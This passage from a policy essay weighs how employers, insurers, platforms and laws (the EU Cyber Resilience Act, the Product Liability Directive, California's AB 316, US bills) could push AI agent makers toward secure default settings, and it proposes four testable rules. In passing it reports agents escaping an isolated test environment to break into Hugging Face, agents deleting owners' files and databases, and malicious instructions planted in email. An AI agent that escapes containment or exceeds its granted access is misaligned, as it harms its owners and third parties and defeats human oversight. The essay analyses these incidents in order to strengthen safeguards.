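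Even perfect scanning would not change what the agent can do. If ClawHub refuses a skill, this hurts the skill's author, who can publish it elsewhere, but the agent's owner keeps the same settings. A registry could do more by requiring each skill to declare the files and services it needs, as phone app stores do for apps, but only if the framework blocked access to any others.

### Employers and public bodies

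Employers best meet the conditions for refusal. They can inspect the computers they manage and fire employees who ignore the rules. They can also require particular settings instead of banning a product, as OpenAI does by making its staff run Codex in a sandbox.

Many employers have banned OpenClaw rather than require particular settings. Wired reported in February 2026 that a Meta executive had told staff to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk being fired. A ban is easier to enforce than a list of settings, since the IT department only has to check whether the program is installed. But as with Amazon's block, employees can't get permission by using the program more safely, and some will run it at home, possibly with work accounts connected.

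China has taken a similar approach in the public sector. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Chinese authorities had warned government agencies and state-run companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Around the same time, some local governments were offering subsidies to businesses that built on it. The restrictions protected sensitive offices but left the program's default unchanged for everyone else.

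Bans put the most pressure on makers that sell to the organizations imposing them. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from business customers, so they would feel pressure if a group of banks refused to buy an agent that could run without a sandbox. OpenClaw is free, so its developers would lose users and reputation from a ban, but no sales. An employer's rules don't cover enthusiasts' home computers, where much of the risk from personal assistants lies.

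### Insurers

An insurer can refuse to cover the harm an agent does, or charge more to cover it. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI became available for American general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures someone or damages their property. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the industry, wrote the exclusions. A business with such an exclusion in its policy may have to pay for the harm itself if its use of AI injures a customer.

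The exclusions apply to generative AI in general, regardless of how an agent is configured. A company that keeps its agents in a sandbox loses the same cover as one that gives them all its passwords. The exclusions may lead some companies to use fewer agents, but they do not reward careful companies. To do that, an insurer would have to offer cover or a lower price in return for a particular setting.

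Insurers have done this before with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020 and 2021, many insurers refused to sell cyber policies to companies that did not use multi-factor authentication. Some enforced the condition. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had overstated how widely it used multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation.

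The evidence that insurers changed companies' security practices is stronger than the evidence that those changes prevented many attacks. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. In 2023 it reported that multi-factor authentication helped only when companies used it for all remote and administrator logins and all sensitive data. Even those companies were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, and multi-factor authentication may explain only part of that difference, because companies that use it so widely probably take other precautions too. A requirement to "use a sandbox" could likewise do little if a company could meet it by sandboxing only a few of its agents.

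Insurers also see less than employers do, because they mostly rely on questionnaires and may learn that an answer was wrong only when a customer makes a claim. An agent's settings are especially hard to check with a questionnaire, because an employee can turn the sandbox off for an afternoon. People who run OpenClaw at home generally have no cyber policy that an insurer could cancel.

### Refusing rivals

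The companies best able to refuse agents often sell competing ones. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) describes court papers in which Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and show customers more advertising. Amazon has complained that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages. After Anthropic's April announcement, Steinberger accused the company of copying popular features from OpenClaw and then locking out open-source competitors. He works for one of Anthropic's main rivals, so he also has an interest.

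The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which John Gilmore co-founded, supported Perplexity in the appeal. EFF says large companies too often use hacking law to bully newcomers that offer people useful tools. The Ninth Circuit similarly wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Amazon replied that website owners are best placed to protect the public from "potentially destructive AI agents", according to a summary by MLex (2026). It also compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Even with a commercial motive, a shop has reasons to worry about software that logs in as its customers. But the appeals court found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing, and the company's evidence of other harm was mostly that the assistant might not choose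 the best product or price.

A fair way to judge such a refusal is to ask whether a rival could end it by becoming safer. The mail blocklists that acted on evidence passed this test, because an owner who closed a relay could get off the list. Amazon has not offered to end its refusal if Meta becomes safer, and Anthropic's terms were about payment.

### Refusing the wrong people

Refusal also shuts out harmless users. When Anthropic blocked tools that imitated Claude Code in January, its abuse filters mistakenly banned some users, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*.

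A later mistake affected people using Claude Code itself. Claude Code includes information about the user's project in what it sends to the model, and Anthropic searched this text for signs of OpenClaw and Hermes, another agent framework. According to Everything-PR, one customer had the file name HERMES.md in a note describing a code change. The customer wasn't running Hermes, but Anthropic's system charged them for extra usage while their plan's allowance went unused.

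Anthropic's customer support did not offer a refund in its first reply. After the story spread, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, posting as trq_, promised everyone affected a full refund and a month's worth of credits, and admitted that the support system was not set up to pass such a complex bug to engineers. Mail blocklists also made mistakes, but a rejected message often came back with the reason, while the customer here got a bill with no explanation.

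## Security law and liability applied to agent software

Amazon blocked rival agents outright, though it could have published security conditions and admitted the agents that met them. A legislature can impose such conditions on everyone who sells an agent. Few current laws were written with agents in mind, but two European laws cover software in general, and a California law deals with harm done by AI.

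### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces these requirements. Makers must supply the products "with a secure by default configuration", which comes close to a general ban on permissive defaults. A maker can agree to a different configuration only with a business customer, for a product tailored to that customer.

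The owner must also be able to reset the product to its original state. Resetting an agent would presumably remove the broad exceptions that many users write to avoid prompts. Other items on the list require the product to protect against unauthorized access, for example through authentication, and to give attackers few ways in (a limited attack surface). A maker that violates these requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

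According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), makers have had reporting duties under the Act since September 11, 2026, and most of the other obligations, including the secure default, start on December 11, 2027. The EU's official register marks the Act as changed, but the current text carries its original publication date of November 2024, which suggests a correction rather than a late amendment.

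Under the reporting rules, a maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. The rules also apply to products on sale before 2027. If authorities publish totals, these reports could show over time how often attackers succeed against agents.

Accidents are harder to fit into the rules. If an agent misreads an instruction and deletes its owner's files, nobody has exploited a flaw. The Act also requires reports of severe security incidents, but a maker could argue that the agent only used access its owner had given it.

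### Which agents the Act covers

The Cyber Resilience Act clearly covers a coding agent that a company sells and the user installs, because the agent is software, connects to a network, and is supplied commercially. Publishing the source code would not exempt it if the company earns money from subscriptions to it. According to the guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Act also covers remote components that the product needs to work. The product therefore probably includes a model or an automatic reviewer on the maker's own servers, but not a model that the user rents separately from another company.

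An agent that runs entirely on a company's servers, and that people use through a website, is probably outside the Act, because the company has not supplied a product that the servers support. If the company also offers a phone app that depends on those servers, the Act covers the servers as part of the app. This is a strange result, since the agent may have the same permissions either way. A hosted agent usually can't reach files on the user's computer, but it may well have access to the user's mail.

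The Act does not apply to a volunteer project that nobody supplies commercially. According to Sorena, a compliance website, outside funding does not automatically make a project commercial, but donations can if they work like a price, for example when only donors get updates.

The Act has a separate category for "stewards", organizations such as foundations that support open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some vulnerabilities. It does not have to meet the secure-default requirement, and the authorities cannot fine it. A foundation that maintained OpenClaw would probably be a steward, so its duties would be much lighter than those of Anthropic or OpenAI, even though most of OpenClaw's default settings are more permissive than those of their coding agents.

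However, a redistributor can lose the exemption. A company that sold small home computers under its own brand with OpenClaw installed would count as the manufacturer and would have to supply secure settings. The Act therefore gives authorities a power over commercial redistributors that Redis's developers lacked. Someone who shares a permissive setup for free would generally remain exempt.

The European Commission published guidance on these boundaries on July 27, 2026. It contains 67 practical examples, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The guidance does not bind courts, but cyberresilienceact.eu expects the authorities that inspect products to use it as their reference point.

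### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products "regardless of fault" (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*), but it does not prescribe any settings. Under this kind of rule, called strict liability, the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

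The directive counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, so it covers the hosted agents that the Cyber Resilience Act probably leaves out. Like that Act, it exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for the software's defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts will presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. From December 2027, a user whose agent came with an insecure default may be able to rely on the Cyber Resilience Act to establish this presumption. The maker would then have to disprove the defect. It also could not reduce its liability by arguing that a hacker contributed to the damage.

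The directive is much narrower in the claims it allows. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Each loss in the next table is assumed to result from a defect in a commercial agent.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant deletes someone's family photos, and there is no backup | Yes | The data is private |
| An agent deletes a freelancer's project files | No | The directive excludes data used for work |
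| A company loses its customer database, as PocketOS did | No | Companies cannot claim |
| An attacker steals someone's login keys but damages nothing | Not by itself | The directive covers destroyed or corrupted data, not stolen data |
| Attackers use hijacked agents to flood a shop's website | No | The shop is a company, and its loss is purely financial |

The directive therefore exposes makers of personal assistants to more liability than makers of coding agents. Businesses can still sue under their contracts or national law. But the directive does almost nothing about the externality in the last row, which was also the problem with Mirai.

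The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The law firm Reed Smith reports that this date comes from a recent correction to the original text, which had put it a day later. Each member state has until December 9, 2026 to pass its own law applying the directive. According to Jones Day (2026), only about a third of the states had published even a draft by June. Dechert names Germany among those that had begun the process. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot use the directive against a company and has to rely on the older national rules.

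The EU's AI Act contains little about permissions. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but access to all its owner's files doesn't by itself make an assistant high-risk. The Act also requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to an investigation cited by Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), about 700 agents carried out the attack. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* concludes that this could qualify as a "serious incident" under the Act only on the ground of serious harm to property.

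### California's AB 316 and the courts

In the United States, the most direct law on the subject is California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still dispute causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm, or argue that someone else was at fault.

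Suppose a company's agent wipes a supplier's database, and the supplier sues both the company and the maker of the agent framework. Neither can argue that the agent acted on its own. The maker can argue that the company caused the loss by leaving an administrator's key on the agent's computer. That argument is weaker if the framework, by default, let the agent read and use every key it found. Each published accident of this kind weakens the argument further, because it makes the next one easier to foresee.

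AB 316 does not exempt open-source developers, but it also creates no new grounds for suing them. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A plaintiff still has to prove everything else, and the law does not require a particular default. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, opponents nonetheless included the industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce, while labour unions supported the bill.

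Courts have already rejected similar excuses for AI that only produces text. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds. The airline had suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves.

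An agent's maker might similarly argue that the user could have refused the command. The German court's answer suggests that an approval prompt may not protect the maker, especially now that Anthropic has published how rarely people catch dangerous commands. But false statements and deleted databases raise different legal issues. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity also favors the maker, because it treated the user as the one who accesses a website through an agent. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the matter "wide open".

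### Voluntary standards from NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards that American companies widely follow, though most are voluntary. In February 2026 it began an AI Agent Standards Initiative. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes the initiative as covering security, identity and how agents work with other systems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also asked the public for advice on securing agents.

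NIST cannot order anyone to change a default, but the law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's work to influence what organizations require when they buy software. Courts may use it too. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard is useful evidence of what careful companies do. If a NIST document recommended a sandbox by default, a defendant would find it harder to justify leaving one off.

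### Liability bills in Congress

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the Trump administration wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. Forkast reports that in March 2026 the FTC declared existing law sufficient for agents. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) disagrees in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, arguing that liability could work but that the law has to change first.

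Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, so an outsider harmed by an agent might get no compensation if everyone took such care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if agents can cause harm in this way.

Strict liability also improves defaults without requiring a court to know the right setting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent does $10 million of damage to strangers each year without a sandbox and $2 million with one, and that the sandbox costs its maker $3 million in support and lost customers. Under strict liability, the maker pays $10 million without the sandbox and $5 million with it, so it turns the sandbox on. Under negligence, it turns the sandbox on only if it expects courts to decide that leaving it off was careless. If courts cannot tell, the maker pays nothing and leaves it off. The comparison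 assumes that every victim sues and gets paid, which is optimistic, as the Mirai case shows.

Several bills would change who pays. None is law.

The AI LEAD Act, whose text congress.wiki reproduces, keeps a design test, under which a claimant would have to prove that a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This test suits defaults well because an alternative often exists already. Anthropic ships Claude Code with a sandbox that is off by default, so a claimant could point to the same product with the sandbox turned on. Anthropic would presumably reply that some tasks don't work inside the sandbox, and the court would have to weigh that limitation against the reduction in risk.

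Other bills focus on what the agent did. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced one that would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

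The SAFE AI Act would go further. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on November 19, 2026. The bill would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and would let states pass stronger laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the bill's measures would apply 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would start in July 2028.

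Liability for third-party harm addresses an externality that Europe's directive does not. But the SAFE AI Act targets companies that develop frontier models, and the agent framework controls the default. Anthropic and OpenAI make both the model and the framework for their own coding agents, so they could respond by tightening the settings. When someone runs OpenClaw with a rented model, the model's developer would be liable for a default it did not choose. That would at least give the developer a reason to require a sandbox as a condition of service, although it would have trouble checking whether users had one.

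Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act deals more with access than with harm. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let agents act for their users on fair terms, according to Forkast. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Warner introduced the bill on July 21 and cited the Hugging Face incident. If it passed, Amazon could no longer simply shut out rival agents. The bill's effect on defaults would depend on which security conditions platforms could still impose.

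### Why access is harder to regulate than passwords

An inspector can quickly check whether two cameras have the same password without knowing how the buyer will use them. Least privilege is harder to check because it limits a program to the access its task needs, so the inspector has to know the task.

An email assistant needs permission to delete mail if its owner wants it to clear out ten years of newsletters, but not if the owner only wants a daily summary of new messages. An inspector sees the same product and the same setting in both cases, and the owner may ask for a summary one day and a clear-out the next.

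The Cyber Resilience Act has the same difficulty. Sorena explains that whether a default is secure depends on the maker's own risk assessment, the product's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable use. A camera's purpose is easy to describe, but the maker of a general assistant can say that its purpose is to do whatever the owner asks, and then defend almost any access as necessary.

But a broad purpose also makes more risks foreseeable. A maker that advertises an assistant for reading mail can hardly claim it didn't foresee that a stranger's email might contain a malicious instruction. An authority could reject a weak risk assessment on that basis, but it would need experts, and the maker would probably bring its own.

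### Four rules that an inspector could test

Some limits don't depend on an agent's task. Neither an assistant that summarizes mail nor one that deletes it needs to let strangers connect without a login. The four rules below apply to a new installation before the owner has changed anything. Existing products follow each rule at least in part.

| Rule | How to test it | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
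| The agent accepts connections only from the same computer | Scan it from a second computer | OpenClaw's default |
| It requires a credential even for local connections | Send it a command without one, including from a web page open in the browser | OpenClaw, for the connections it tightened in March 2026 |
| The operating system limits the files and internet addresses its commands can reach | Have it run a script that writes outside the project folder and contacts an unapproved address, and refuse any requests for more access | Codex's sandbox for changing files and using the network |
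| It cannot run with its checks off until a person has taken a deliberate step | Try to turn them off from a script and from the settings in a downloaded project | Claude Code's warning when someone first uses its bypass option |

A law with only the first rule would repeat MongoDB's mistake of relying on the listening address alone. The sandbox test needs a second part, in which the inspector prevents the sandbox from starting and checks that the agent then refuses to run commands. Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic documented it in May 2026, would have failed this part by default.

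The last rule targets attacks like the one on Nx, in which Claude Code's warning helped only users who had never accepted it. A stricter version would require a person to confirm again after a set time or for each new project.

An agent could pass all four tests and still delete its owner's inbox. A fifth test could partly address this by checking that the agent initially requests read-only access to mail, if the mail service offers it. For the remaining risk, liability is a better tool than a rule, because a court can consider the task the owner set and the harm that followed.

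The EU could adopt such tests without passing another law. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, as under the EU's radio equipment rules, companies that follow a recognized European standard are presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. A standard for agents could include the four tests, and experts could revise it more quickly than a legislature could revise the Act.

### Objections to regulating agent defaults

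One objection is cost. The tests take minutes, but a maker also has to document its compliance, answer confused customers and repair whatever the new default breaks. This work is a greater burden for a company with ten employees than for OpenAI. A badly chosen default can also reduce safety. A sandbox that stopped people from installing ordinary packages could push them to turn off all the checks, as constant prompts did.

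Some of the rules are harder to justify than others because they impose a greater burden. Accepting only local connections and requiring authentication cause little trouble on a personal computer. Limits on file and network access are more of a burden, though Codex shows that a commercial product can ship with them. The rule could also let makers approve common destinations in advance, such as the main package libraries, but this would leave attackers a limited route for sending data out.

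Open-source software is harder to regulate. Exempting volunteers would miss some of the agents with the broadest access, but including them could expose people who earn nothing from their work to paperwork and claims they can't afford, and some would stop publishing. Both European laws therefore put the duty on those who supply software commercially. That is probably the right choice, because a company that profits from a free framework can pay for safe settings. However, it leaves out enthusiasts who download OpenClaw directly from its developers, and they may know no more about security than people who buy it ready-made.

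The remaining objection is that it is too early to set fixed rules for agents, and recent history gives it some support. In mid-2025, a cautious legislator might well have required agents to ask for approval before every command, since that was Claude Code's default and sounded safe. Such a law would have forced makers to keep a control that hardly worked in Anthropic's later experiment, and might have stopped them from replacing it with a better one.

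That example is a good reason not to write a particular form of review into law, but a much weaker reason to leave an agent's access unregulated. Denying access by default has been standard advice since 1975, and it applies however capable the model is. A rule that an agent's commands may not write outside the chosen folder would leave makers free to enforce it with a container, a virtual machine or some new method. The Hugging Face incident shows that such barriers can fail against capable agents, so tests of the barriers would have to become harder as models improve. Delaying regulation also carries a risk, because agents that people install in the meantime may keep their old settings for years.
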